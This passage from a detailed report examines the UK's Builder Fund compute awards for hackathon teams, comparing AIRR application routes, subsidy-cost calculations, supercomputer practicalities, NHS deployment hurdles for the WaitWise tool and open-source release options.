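Larger models also fit on a single Isambard-AI GPU, which has 96 GB of memory. The company OnPrem.ai, which tested Apertus 1.5 before release, fit the 70-billion-parameter version on one GPU of that size by storing most of its parameters in a more compact form.

Few new public tools get 120,000 requests a day, so a live service would leave most of the award unused. Bulk inference is a better use. At 800 tokens per second, a team could have the 32-billion-parameter model generate a billion tokens of synthetic data (artificial training examples) in about 350 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on that data would take another 39. Evaluation takes even less compute. A test of 10,000 questions takes under three GPU-hours if the answers are short, and at least 35 if the model reasons for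 10,000 tokens per question. A team could therefore test every version of its tool on a large set of questions, which few teams do during a weekend hackathon.

### Whether the winning tools need it

The four named winners are applications built on existing models. The two with public code already run on a desktop computer, and a supercomputer can't fill the gaps in their data.

NeMo-Ray's team could use 10,000 GPU-hours to make more than 66,000 maps of London's radio coverage, even if a GH200 took the same nine minutes per map as a desktop machine. They could then test how well the network works with thousands of different combinations of failed masts. Codeborough's builders could generate a few hundred thousand questions in the style of real residents, use them to find the tool's mistakes, and fine-tune a smaller model that runs on a cheaper computer. WaitWise's developers could test it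 on invented patient records, but they would need real ones to show that it finds the patients hospitals miss.

For Codeborough and WaitWise, such work would take hundreds of GPU-hours, or perhaps a couple of thousand with many repeats. The minimum award of 10,000 is more than most desktop agents can sensibly use, and mainly suits a team that wants to move on from its hackathon project to training a specialised model. Alford gives no reason for the minimum. An even split of the 160,000 hours among a full field of 40 teams would have given each team 4,000, more than twice what the average early project on Isambard-AI used.

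## Getting an allocation and meeting its conditions

Teams apply to the Builder Fund through the link in Alford's post, and those selected must then pass UKRI's eligibility checks. Alford does not explain what UKRI checks, how long a team has to use its hours, or whether it must contribute its own money. The closest guide is how UKRI treats other applicants for time on the same machines.

According to the government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, every AIRR project team must do its work in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there. The government gives out all AIRR time under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits the help that public bodies can give to organisations that sell goods or services. Under this law, a small company may have to spend tens of thousands of pounds of its own money as a condition of getting free computer time.

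### The other routes

In 2026, developers could apply for public compute through six routes besides the Builder Fund. Only two, Gateway and Rapid Access, were taking applications in early December. BriCS describes both as rolling calls, which have no deadline. They are also the only application routes the UK government now lists on its main AIRR page.

| Route | Who can apply | Amount | Time to use it | Status in early December 2026 |
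|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder Fund | Selected Hack for Impact teams | 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours | Not stated | Link posted in June, no closing date given |
| Gateway | Businesses of any size, charities, non-profits, research organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered micro, small and medium businesses | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open |
| Innovator | As for Gateway | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | Closed 16 January |
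| AI open access call | Academia, industry, public sector and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Closed 17 July |
| Cloud access call | UK-registered small and medium businesses | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Not stated | Closed 24 July |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups doing substantial AI research in the UK | Not stated | Not stated | Initial round closed |

Applicants should check dates, because old guidance stays online. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, still lists the Innovator route as "currently available", although it gives the route's closing date as January.

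Innovator was the next step up from Gateway, and UKRI expected applicants to have already used a Gateway award. Anyone who had not would get a one-month trial, and UKRI would release the full allocation only if it showed that the work was feasible and could be scaled up. The open access call later took over Innovator's subject areas and also covered fields such as fusion energy and medical research.

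The *Cloud access call* was open for only a week. The department planned to give about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credits with commercial cloud providers. The total, up to about £8 million, is sixteen times the stated value of the Builder Fund. Eligible firms not selected in a ballot would go on a reserve list, and the department said it might run further rounds. Having a draft ready would help a firm that wants to apply, since a week is little time to write one.

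Sovereign AI is a poor match for most hackathon projects. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* describes AIRR time for "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". Sovereign AI judges these companies partly on whether they have a path to growth and a real need for large amounts of compute. Competition is also stiff, with over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours received by June, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

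A successful team that used up 20,000 hours in the autumn and needed 60,000 more would have found no public call open for that amount in December.

### What the Builder Fund adds

Builder Fund awards are the same size as those on the two open routes. A small company that won a prize in June could have requested 20,000 GPU-hours through Rapid Access without entering the hackathon, so the fund offers such companies no more hours than they could already request. It is more useful to universities, charities and non-profits, which can't use Rapid Access and can get at most 10,000 hours from a Gateway award. The advantage for them is still modest, because UKRI lets one researcher submit any number of Gateway applications as long as each stands on its own.

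The hours may be easier to get through the Builder Fund, however. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics for the government. The evaluation found that the machines had enough capacity to meet demand in the period studied, but that demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity" as Sovereign AI handed out more time. UKRI now limits the hours it gives out in each Gateway round according to how busy the machines are. If the government has reserved 160,000 hours for the hackathon teams, they don't have to compete with other Gateway applicants for those hours, though chips may not be available on a given day.

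The bigger difference is in how the government selects projects. Gateway assessors ask how an application is novel or innovative in its use of AI. Codeborough would struggle to answer that, because it applies an existing model to council data. The Builder Fund's criteria suit it much better, since they concern further development and public benefit. The Builder Fund is also the only one of the three meant specifically for open-source tools. Gateway assessors also ask how a project's outputs will contribute to wider research or innovation, so promising to publish the code should help, but UKRI does not require applicants to do so.

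i.AI's mentoring is the other real addition. Neither Gateway nor Rapid Access offers anything like it, although the cloud call did promise software engineers from the Hartree Centre, a public supercomputing centre, to projects that needed them. Teams apply for mentoring separately from compute, so the government could have offered it without the Builder Fund and sent the teams to the existing routes for their hours.

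A scheme that seeks out developers still has some merit. Salmon reports that universities have been AIRR's heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. An independent developer may never have heard of Gateway, or may have assumed that a national supercomputer was for physicists. But the government could have told all 40 hackathon teams about the open routes in one email.

A team eligible for both the Builder Fund and Gateway should consider which to use first. UKRI gives priority on Gateway to applicants who have never used AIRR, and a team that has already used Builder Fund hours would presumably lose that priority. But those hours would be useful experience to show in a larger call. In the open access call, assessors looked for previous use of GPUs and for evidence that the research could not progress without more of them.

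### Teams without an organisation

UKRI gives AIRR time to organisations, which is awkward for open-source developers. Members of a hackathon team may have only just met, and many useful open-source projects depend on one person working at home. UKRI describes Gateway as serving "academia, commercial and individual research", but an individual still needs an organisation to apply.

Under UKRI's November 2025 guidance, a Gateway project can be led by a business with a Companies House registration number, a charity, a not-for-profit organisation, or a research organisation eligible for UKRI funding, such as a university, research institute or NHS body. UKRI's current Gateway terms, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, also require the project lead to have a contract with the lead organisation that lasts longer than the project.

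A university is usually the best host. Academic organisations don't have to match the compute with their own spending, and the project lead can be a research software engineer rather than a professor. A student without a staff contract would need to find an employee to lead the project. UKRI welcomes collaborations, so the other members can come from elsewhere. The main difficulty is finding a member of staff who cares enough about the tool to take responsibility for it, and whose university will agree to host it before the team loses interest.

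Forming a company is quicker and leaves the developers in charge. Registering one online is cheap, usually takes days, and makes the team eligible for both Gateway and Rapid Access. The founder who leads the project still needs a contract with the company. The company must meet the spending rules described below, which will be difficult if it has no income.

An existing charity or non-profit could also apply through Gateway, and some already look after open-source projects. Such a body would normally face the same spending rules as a company, because UKRI exempts only academic organisations. An NHS trust would be a natural host for WaitWise, which needs patients' records. UKRI's guidance does not define "academic", so the trust would need to ask whether it is exempt. The obvious partner for Codeborough would be a London council, but UKRI does not name councils among the bodies that can lead.

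Alford mentions only "teams", not organisations. UKRI's eligibility checks could be lighter for the Builder Fund than for Gateway, but assuming so would be risky. A team without a host organisation should start looking for one as soon as it applies.

### The form

Applications for Gateway and Rapid Access go through a website called the AIRRPortal. UKRI's *AIRR Portal* sets out the steps:

1. Sign in with a university account, or register an email address and use the one-time code that arrives there.
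2. Find the call in the list of open calls and create a proposal with a title of up to 150 characters.
3. Write a summary of up to 1,000 characters that the team would be happy to see published, and enter the length of the project in days.
4. Choose a machine, Isambard-AI or Zenith.
5. Download two templates, fill them in and upload them.

One template covers the organisation, the project's costs, any earlier subsidies and the number of GPU-hours the team wants. The other contains the assessment questions, the only part that assessors score, so a team should put its best material there and keep the public summary simple.

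Including a link is the mistake open-source developers are most likely to make. UKRI rejects any application with links to outside websites as ineligible, so a team cannot link to its public code, the most natural evidence it has. The NeMo-Ray team, for example, would have to write out what its program does, how the team tested it and what remains to be built, instead of pointing to its GitHub page. The cloud call was less strict, as assessors would only ignore the links.

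UKRI wants every team member to have an official organisational email address that identifies them by name. It rules out Gmail addresses and shared company accounts, so a new company needs its own domain before it applies. Applicants may use generative AI to help write the form, but the lead is responsible for its accuracy.

### Review and waiting times

A member of the joint UKRI and BIST team gives each Gateway application what UKRI calls a "light touch" review. The reviewer looks for novelty, a clear account of what the project will produce and who will benefit, and a link to government priorities such as the NHS or economic growth.

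The reviewer places each application in one of three tiers. UKRI gives hours to top-tier applications first. If there are too few hours for all of them, it chooses among them by a partly random process that gives priority to newcomers to AIRR. Any hours left in that round may go to some middle-tier applications by the same process. UKRI does not carry unsuccessful applications over to the next round, so even a team that missed out by chance has to ask to be considered again.

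UKRI aims to make Gateway awards every two weeks and to give successful teams access about a month after they apply. Its earlier target, a maximum of two months, still appears online in the November 2025 guidance.

Rapid Access is even faster. UKRI's current terms for that route, also titled *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, provide for weekly reviews and access within two weeks. The review is also simpler: the reviewer checks whether the project fits AIRR's remit, whether AIRR would add something to it, and whether its compliance information raises any concerns. The reviewer isn't asked to assess novelty, and UKRI mentions no tiers or random selection. For a small company with a plain, useful product, this currently looks like the easiest way to get public compute in Britain.

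The larger open access call had a more demanding process. The UK government used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Each applicant received up to five proposals to rate, and anyone who failed to return the reviews on time had their own proposal rejected automatically. Organisers assigned proposals so that the scores an applicant gave could not affect their own ranking, which removed the temptation to mark down rivals. They then sorted the proposals into tiers and used partial randomisation, as on Gateway, but only among proposals that had passed a quality threshold.

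Allocating supercomputer time by lottery makes sense for applications near the cut-off, where reviewers often disagree and small differences in score mean very little. Such a demanding selection process is worthwhile for requests of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours but would be excessive for 10,000.

### From offer to first login

A successful applicant gets a formal offer letter from UKRI, which includes the terms and any subsidy notice. The project lead fills in an equality monitoring form and then receives a link to the project on the portal. Logging in and using the compute counts as accepting the terms, so the team should read the letter before anyone logs in.

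A company should check especially for limits on commercial use. Isambard's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the machine's grant terms, includes the principle "No commercial use of the Isambard AI Research Resource". Yet UKRI offers Rapid Access on the same machine to firms developing products for market. The excerpt uses a government taskforce's former name, so it was probably written before UKRI opened the machine to firms on these terms. UKRI presumably intends the newer rules to take precedence, but a company with a commercial plan should get written confirmation.

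On both open routes, recipients must use their hours within three months. Applicants can ask for a start date up to a month after they apply, but they can't postpone it once UKRI has made the award. UKRI grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. This schedule is hard for people with day jobs. A team that begins cleaning its data after the award arrives could easily lose half its time before it trains anything. Teams are better off cleaning their data first and applying once their code runs.

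A team that has used over 90% of its hours can ask for a single top-up of 50%, provided it has enough time left to use the extra hours. On a 10,000-hour Gateway award, the top-up is 5,000 hours. A team that passes 9,000 hours after two months has one month to use the remaining 1,000 and the extra 5,000, enough to keep eight GPUs running day and night. Doing heavy runs early leaves more time to use the top-up.

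Three months is also the safest assumption for a Builder Fund award, because a team that plans for three months loses nothing if the government allows longer.

### What a company has to spend

Free computer time from a public body can count as a subsidy, because it gives the company that receives it an advantage over competitors that don't. On Gateway and Rapid Access, UKRI therefore caps the value of the compute as a share of the project's total eligible costs, and the organisation has to fund the rest itself.

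The cap depends on the organisation's size and the type of work. It is lower for experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to build or improve a product, than for feasibility studies, which test whether an idea could work, or industrial research, which seeks new knowledge for future products.

DSIT valued the Builder Fund's hours at about £3.13 each, so 10,000 hours are worth £31,250. For a small firm doing experimental development, the compute can cover at most 45% of the project's eligible costs. Those costs must therefore total at least £31,250 ÷ 0.45, or about £69,400, and the firm must cover the remaining £38,200 or so. For a feasibility study the cap is 70%, so the minimum total is about £44,600 and the firm's share is about £13,400.

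| Firm and type of work | Cap on compute | Total eligible costs needed | Firm's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small, feasibility study or industrial research | 70% | £44,600 | £13,400 |
| Micro or small, experimental development | 45% | £69,400 | £38,200 |
| Medium, feasibility study or industrial research | 60% | £52,100 | £20,800 |
| Medium, experimental development | 35% | £89,300 | £58,000 |

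These figures double for 20,000 hours, so a small firm doing experimental development would need to cover about £76,400. Large companies can't use Rapid Access, but they can apply through Gateway, where their caps are 50% and 25%.

The firm must spend its share on the project rather than pay it to UKRI, which says it would welcome spending on software development and AI training for staff. An established small business may therefore already be spending enough. For example, two developers who each cost £75,000 a year in salary and overheads would cost £37,500 if they worked only on this project for three months, just short of the £38,200 the firm needs.

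A company formed after a hackathon is in a much worse position. Its founders may be working without pay, and unpaid work may not count as a cost. They should ask UKRI whether it does before they apply. Even the full £10,000 Mozilla stipend would not cover one firm's share of a feasibility study.

Most hackathon winners would probably fall under the lower cap too, because turning a working prototype into a tool the public can rely on is fairly typical experimental development. A team might describe a first project as a feasibility study if it really is one, such as a test of whether a small fine-tuned model can replace a large one. The difference is almost £25,000 for a small firm, so the category is worth getting right, but misdescribing the project would be foolish because the firm is legally responsible for complying with the subsidy rules.

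The calculation also depends on the price of a GPU-hour. UKRI's guidance doesn't give a price for either route, and the £3.13 figure comes from a press release about a different scheme. At £1.50 an hour, close to what Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, the small firm's share of an experimental development project would fall from £38,200 to about £18,300. A higher price makes the Builder Fund look bigger, but if UKRI used the same price, accepting the hours would also cost a company more.

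The cheapest approach is to ask for fewer hours. A desktop agent like Codeborough might need 2,000 GPU-hours, which are worth £6,250 at the government's valuation. A small firm doing experimental development would then have to spend about £7,600 of its own money. Gateway offers "up to" 10,000 hours, so a request of this size should be possible there. The Builder Fund's smallest award is 10,000 hours, and if the same caps apply to it, a company would have to commit five times as much.

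A top-up has a similar effect because UKRI reassesses the subsidy before granting one. An extra 5,000 hours would raise a small firm's share of an experimental development project by about £19,100.

Universities don't have to state their project costs or contribute a share. The same tool could therefore get 10,000 hours at no cost through a university but require £38,200 of spending through a company. If the Codeborough team at Loughborough wants to commercialise its tool through a company, it would do well to do the computing while the tool is still a university project.

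### Whether the caps apply to the Builder Fund

Neither the press release nor Alford's post mentions caps, a company's own share or a method of valuing the hours for subsidy purposes. The Subsidy Control Act applies, as it does to all AIRR time, but it is unclear how officials chose to comply with it.

The fund's organisers could have used the Subsidy Control Act 2022's exemption for small subsidies, known as minimal financial assistance. It applies when an organisation receives no more than £315,000 in total from public bodies over three financial years. The Hartree Centre (2026), which is part of UKRI, includes this ceiling in its own grant terms. Hartree counts the year of the award and the next two, whereas the Act counts the current year and the previous two, so a firm should keep a record of everything it receives.

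The largest Builder Fund award, 20,000 hours, is worth about £62,500, a fifth of the ceiling, so most new companies would stay well below it. The exemption would also suit the scheme, because asking a weekend team to find £38,200 would shut out many of the people the hackathon was supposed to attract. In the cloud call, a full £400,000 award would have exceeded the ceiling on its own, and the department planned to use a "streamlined" route, a ready-made scheme that lets officials approve research subsidies without assessing each one from scratch.

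But the caps can still apply to a small award. UKRI applies them to a 10,000-hour Gateway award, which is worth only a tenth of the ceiling. The Builder Fund's award sizes exactly match those of Gateway and Rapid Access, which suggests that UKRI may process Builder Fund teams through the same forms. Before accepting an award, a company should therefore ask whether the caps apply and what price UKRI puts on an hour. Until it has the answers, it should budget for the full share.

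## Running a project and turning it into a public service

The Builder Fund's GPU-hours help a team train and test its tool. They are little use for running it as a public service, because AIRR's machines are research computers and awards are short. A team therefore has to move its project twice, first from the hackathon's desktop computer to a supercomputer, then to a permanent host.

### The machines

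Much GPU software works with only one manufacturer's chips, so how much code a team has to change depends on which machine it gets. The table compares the two current AIRR machines and their predecessor Dawn, using figures from BriCS's *How Isambard works* and *Job scheduling*, and from the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, *Dawn* and *Running jobs on DAWN*.

| | Isambard-AI | Zenith | Dawn |
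|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | NVIDIA GH200 | AMD MI355X | Intel Max 1550 |
| Memory per GPU | 96 GB | 288 GB | 128 GB |
| GPUs per node | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Main processor | Arm | x86 | x86 |
| GPU software | CUDA | ROCm | oneAPI |
| Longest job | 24 hours | Not stated | 36 hours |

A Builder Fund team is unlikely to use Dawn. The health technology site HTN reported that Zenith replaces it, although one University of Cambridge page still lists both as part of AIRR. A team that did use Dawn would need a few extra lines of code and Intel's extension for PyTorch, the software library most AI developers use to write their models.

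Zenith opened to early users in August 2026. Each of its GPUs has three times the memory of an Isambard-AI GPU and reads it twice as fast, so a GPU-hour on Zenith can do more work. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes two GPUs on Isambard-AI but only one on Zenith. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the same method needs about 512 GB of memory. That would just fit on two Zenith GPUs, but would take at least six on Isambard-AI, spread over two nodes.

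The University of Cambridge says PyTorch code written for NVIDIA chips generally runs on Zenith unchanged once the user installs AMD's version of the library. Code written directly in CUDA, NVIDIA's own programming system, needs more work. NeMo-Ray's team should check its radio simulation for CUDA code before choosing Zenith.

### From a desktop to a queue

The hackathon's desktops prepare teams for Isambard-AI better than most computers do. Their GB10 chip has an Arm processor, as Isambard-AI does, while most PCs use x86 processors, and software compiled for one type does not run on the other. A team would therefore have to rebuild its software when moving from an ordinary laptop to Isambard-AI, or from a hackathon desktop to Zenith.

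Even the desktop and Isambard-AI differ. The GB10's GPU, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, can calculate directly with four-bit numbers. Isambard-AI's Hopper GPUs cannot, so a model that the team compressed to four bits for the desktop may need another format there. The desktop's processor and GPU also share 128 GB of memory, so it can hold a 100 GB model that is too big for one Isambard-AI GPU.

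Many developers pack a program and its libraries into a container so that it runs the same way on different computers. Docker, the usual program for this, is not available on Isambard-AI. Users instead run Apptainer, which can convert Docker containers if they contain Arm software. In its *Machine Learning Packages*, BriCS recommends recent versions of AI software. It advises users to install the software on a compute node because some packages fail to install properly on the login computers, which have no GPUs.

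The queue is a bigger change for most developers. A desktop program starts when someone runs it, but on Isambard-AI the user asks a scheduler called Slurm for a number of GPUs and a length of time, and the job starts when those GPUs are free. Most people submit a script and log out. For debugging, BriCS keeps a small pool of nodes where a user can run one job of up to eight hours, with usage counted at 1.5 times the normal rate. Eight hours of debugging on one GPU therefore counts as 12 GPU-hours, far fewer than are lost when a long training run fails because of a typing error.

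BriCS measures usage in node-hours, each equal to four GPU-hours, so an award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears in the team's account as 2,500 node-hours. The smallest possible request is one GPU, even for work that needs only ordinary processors. Cleaning data on the supercomputer would therefore waste GPU-hours, and a laptop can often do the job.

The team should also settle who can have an account before UKRI issues the award. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow project leaders to create accounts only for employees of organisations named on the award, which is a strange rule for an open-source scheme. A volunteer who wrote half the code at the hackathon may be unable to log in if none of those organisations employs them.

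### Using many GPUs at once

The easiest way to use many GPUs is to give each one separate work. At nine minutes per map, NeMo-Ray's team could make about 66,000 radio maps with a 10,000-hour award, and no map depends on another. BriCS lets each user run up to 256 jobs at a time and have up to 512 running or waiting, so the team could submit 512 jobs of 130 maps each. Each job would take 19.5 hours, and with 256 GPUs free, the team would use the whole award in under two days.

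In its *Resource Management Model*, BriCS expects projects to spread their use evenly over the award. For 10,000 hours over three months, that means about 770 hours a week. Some unevenness is unavoidable in a short project, but BriCS would probably object to a very large burst, so a team planning one should ask first.

Training one model on several GPUs is harder. If the model fits on a single GPU, each GPU can hold a full copy and work on different examples, and the GPUs average their corrections after every step. If it doesn't fit, the software has to divide the model between the GPUs, which then exchange data constantly. Connections within a node are much faster than those between nodes, so a small team does best to stay within one node. On Zenith, this also avoids a problem with PyTorch's standard launcher, torchrun, which currently fails across nodes, so users have to start multi-node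 jobs another way.

Isambard-AI stops every job after 24 hours. A five-day training run therefore needs at least five jobs, and the program has to save its progress regularly so that the next job can continue. If it saves every hour on four GPUs, a crash loses at most four GPU-hours of work. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each full save takes about 112 GB, and a user's 5 TiB of working storage holds about 49 of them. Jobs also won't start unless the account can cover the whole time requested, so a team near the end of its award may need to request shorter ones.

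BriCS does not back up any of this storage. After the project's end date, the team loses access and BriCS deletes whatever is left, including home directories, according to its *Storage spaces*. The team needs to copy the trained model, scripts and test results elsewhere before then, and could lose them if it leaves this to the last day.

### Why a live tool can't stay there

A public tool needs a permanent address and has to respond whenever someone uses it. On Isambard-AI, a node is allocated to a user only while a job is running. A team could keep a tool running by submitting successive jobs, but the tool would be offline while each job waited in the queue. After three months, the likely length of a Builder Fund award, it would stop altogether.

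The University of Bristol promises no level of availability and may turn the system off. It limits its liability to £1,000, with few exceptions, and restricts use to the research project named in the award. For the larger open access call, the UK government also reserves the right to pause projects for "urgent national requirements". It has not published such a condition for the Builder Fund, but BriCS can suspend or cancel any job to protect the service.

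Outages can disrupt access for a week or more, which a researcher can wait out but a hospital that relies on a tool to find missing patients can't. Dawn went offline on 27 June 2026 during a heatwave, and users did not get full access back until 6 July, according to OpenWeather's *Too hot to compute* (2026). In March, the University of Cambridge provisionally scheduled a shutdown of up to eight days from 8 December for work on the data centre's power supply (*West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption*). The affected services include the RDS storage system, where Zenith users are told to keep their software, so teams on Zenith should check whether the plan still stands.

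### Where it could run, and who would pay

The cheapest place to host the service permanently is a small computer that the user's organisation owns. NVIDIA launched the DGX Spark, one of the hackathon desktops, at $3,999, or about £3,000. Even running at its full 240 watts all year, it would use about £500 of electricity at 25p per kilowatt-hour.

Such a machine can serve many people if the model is small. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, plus the working data for 16 requests, the chip has to read about 16 GB for each step. Its memory delivers about 273 GB per second, which allows 17 steps per second, or about 270 tokens across the 16 requests. If real software reaches half of this speed, a 500-token answer takes a little under four seconds of the machine's time, so the machine could write over 20,000 answers a day. If demand in the busiest hour is three times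 the average, about 7,000 is more realistic. The supercomputer hours could be most valuable for fine-tuning a small model until it does the job of a large one, because the saving lasts after the award has ended.

Commercial cloud suits a tool whose traffic varies or whose users have nobody to look after a machine. Renting one GPU all year costs about £13,000 at £1.50 an hour, and over £80,000 at the $12.50 an hour that ExCALIBUR found. Renting a whole GPU makes little sense for a tool with few users, because many companies host open models and charge by the token. At an assumed price of £1 per million tokens, 1,000 requests a day of 2,000 tokens each would cost £730 a year. The main cost would then be paying someone to keep the tool working.

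A tool that uses confidential records is usually best run on the public body's own systems. A hospital, for example, already has the data there, along with staff who control access to it. The hospital would also have to pay, which would help show whether it wants the tool. Grants may be available for the transition. One aim of Sovereign AI's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* is to cut NHS waiting lists, but the competition is for start-ups, so a university team or volunteer group would probably have to form a company. AMD, Dell and the University of Cambridge also plan a lab where healthcare organisations can build and validate AI tools, according to the IET's *UK Sovereign AI Lab to be hosted at the University of Cambridge*.

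### WaitWise in a hospital

WaitWise, the hackathon winner that looks for forgotten patients on NHS waiting lists, shows how much work can remain after a good demonstration. It needs no new scientific idea, since finding a patient with no next appointment may take little more than a database search, and any decent language model can draft a letter. But as far as anyone has reported, no hospital is using it.

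The hospital would first have to establish that it can lawfully use patients' records for the tool. Data protection law requires a legal basis for using health data, and the tool would also need a formal assessment of the risks to patients' privacy. The duty of confidentiality applies separately. Staff can generally use records to arrange a patient's own care without asking each time, but this does not entitle outside developers to copy the records to train a model. The developers would normally need patients' consent, properly anonymised data, or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which the Health Research Authority handles for research.

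The University of Bristol's *Data Processing Terms* let users submit health data to Isambard-AI, but make the users' organisation responsible for having a lawful basis and for keeping backups. BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans attempts to re-identify people from anonymised or pseudonymised data, except for a "legitimate and approved business function". WaitWise has to identify patients to write to them, so the sensible arrangement is to train on invented records at Bristol and do everything that involves real patients inside the hospital.

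The next step is clinical safety, for which NHS England has two standards. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes health software, and DCB0160 to the one that uses it. Both require a qualified clinician to oversee a record of what could go wrong and how the organisation will prevent it. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a team should check for the current versions. For WaitWise, the obvious dangers include sending a letter to someone who has died, or one that gives a patient another person's details. A less obvious danger is that staff stop looking for lost patients themselves because they assume the software has found them all.

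Whether WaitWise is a medical device depends on what its makers intend it to do. If it only spots missing appointments and drafts routine letters, it is probably administrative software, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not regulate as a device. If it ranks patients by how urgently they need treatment, it probably is a device and needs the right marking before a hospital can use it. The memos to clinicians are harder to classify. NHS England said in its 2025 guidance on AI that takes notes during consultations that software which uses generative AI to summarise would likely count as a device, and a memo that summarises a patient's history comes close to this. The team could avoid much of the problem by listing only dates and missing steps in the memos.

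NHS buyers assess software against the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover data protection, technical security, clinical safety, usability and how well the software connects with other systems. A supplier that handles patient data must also complete the NHS's Data Security and Protection Toolkit, an annual self-assessment. This is a lot of paperwork for a small team, and help from i.AI's mentors or an experienced NHS supplier could save them months.

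Testing should start on old records, where hospital staff can check which patients had been missed. False alarms matter more in real use than in a demonstration. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 people waiting and has lost track of 500 of them. A tool that finds 90% of the lost patients and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 450 correct alerts and 2,475 false ones, so only about one alert in six would be right. At five minutes each, staff would need about 244 hours to check them. If the tool wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the others, there would be about 700 alerts, most of them correct, and checking would take about 58 hours.

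After that, the tool could run on current records without sending anything, while staff compare its alerts with their own. It should draft real letters only after this stage, and a member of staff should approve each one. The hospital also needs to name a manager who is responsible for the tool, can switch it off, and will answer a patient who receives the wrong letter, because an outside team of developers can't take on that role.

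WaitWise would have competition too. NHS Midlands and Lancashire and its partner Digital Space won a 2025 award for a cloud-based tool that helps hospitals check their waiting lists. A hospital may reasonably prefer a tool that other NHS organisations already use. WaitWise's best chance might be to offer its letter drafting as an open-source addition to such a tool.

### What i.AI's mentors can add

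The government says little about what the mentoring involves, and Alford gives no number of hours or end date. The mentoring is probably more useful for learning how public bodies test and adopt software than for help with programming, which the winners can evidently do already.

i.AI has relevant experience. It built Caddy with Citizens Advice, the charity network that gives free help with problems such as debt, benefits and housing. An adviser types in a client's question, and Caddy searches trusted sources and drafts an answer. A supervisor checks the draft before the adviser uses it. The government reported that Caddy halved advisers' response times in trials and that 80% of its answers were ready to use without further editing.

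Those are good results, but they come from the government's account of its own tool, and they measure speed and draft quality rather than whether clients' problems were solved. The remaining 20% also show why the supervisor matters. WaitWise could copy this arrangement almost exactly, with hospital staff approving the letters. But i.AI developed Caddy with an organisation whose advisers were ready to try it, while a hackathon team has to find such a partner after the hackathon.

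The Open-Source AI Fellowship supports this kind of work more generously than the Builder Fund does. In *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the government offered AI experts 12 months inside government to build open-source public tools, with a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The fellows began in January 2026, so their year is nearly over. The grant is worth about £750,000, more than the stated value of the whole Builder Fund, and it funds people rather than computing time. For a tool like WaitWise, a year of a good engineer's work would help far more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The fellowship also has a commercial side, since the government named Meta's Llama models as an example of what fellows would use.

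### How failure would show

A failed project may look healthy because its website and code can stay online when nobody uses them. Downloads are a poor guide to whether people use a tool. Better measures for WaitWise would be how many staff open the list of alerts each week and how many patients get an appointment as a result. If both numbers are close to zero six months after the trial begins, the hospital does not need the tool or cannot fit it into its work.

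The loss of a maintainer is easier to see from outside. Security fixes stop, users' questions go unanswered, and the data goes out of date. Without someone to update its stored map files, Codeborough will eventually direct people to libraries that have closed. One named person with a few paid hours a week could prevent this, and the team should know who that is before it uses its award.

A project's funding may run out on a predictable date. NHS budgets start in April, so a team that begins a three-month award in January would need a hospital to set aside money for the tool before the final results are in. More GPU-hours won't help if no organisation will pay to run the tool, which might cost only a few hundred pounds a year if it is lightly used.

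## Releasing the work openly

A Builder Fund team might publish its application, a model, the data and code used to train the model, and its tests. Most hackathon teams made only some of these themselves. For example, Codeborough's builders wrote the application, but NVIDIA trained the Nemotron model it uses. The parts that developers release, and the licence for each part, determine what other people can do with a tool.

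### The parts of a release

| Part | What others can do with it | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Run the tool, find faults, adapt it for another city | Find out how the model was trained |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it | See what it learned from, or rebuild it |
| Training data | Look for errors, bias and private details, or train a different model | Repeat the training without the code |
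| Training code and settings | Repeat or improve the method | Get the same model without the data |
| Evaluations | Check the team's claims and compare other models | Run the tool |

Evaluations are test questions with their expected answers and the tool's scores. They are easy to leave out, but a public body may need them more than anything else in the table. With 500 questions from residents and a checked answer to each, a council could find out in an afternoon whether a newer or cheaper model does the job just as well.

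Code published online is still under copyright, so others need a licence from the owner to reuse it. The MIT licence on Codeborough and the Apache 2.0 licence on NeMo-Ray both allow commercial use and private changes. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to any patents the contributors hold in the code. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. This stops companies from turning a public tool into a closed product, but it also discourages some from using the code.

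A team that fine-tunes a model must usually still follow the base model's licence. A team that uses LoRA can choose to publish only the parameters it added, which make a fairly small file, and let users get the base model from its developer. The fine-tuning data may belong to someone else, and permission to train on it does not always include permission to republish it.

### What counts as open-source AI

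The most prominent definition comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its *Open Source AI Definition*, which OSI's board approved in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what OSI calls "data information".

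Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not always include the data. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to critics, sorts training data by what the law allows:

- Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on.
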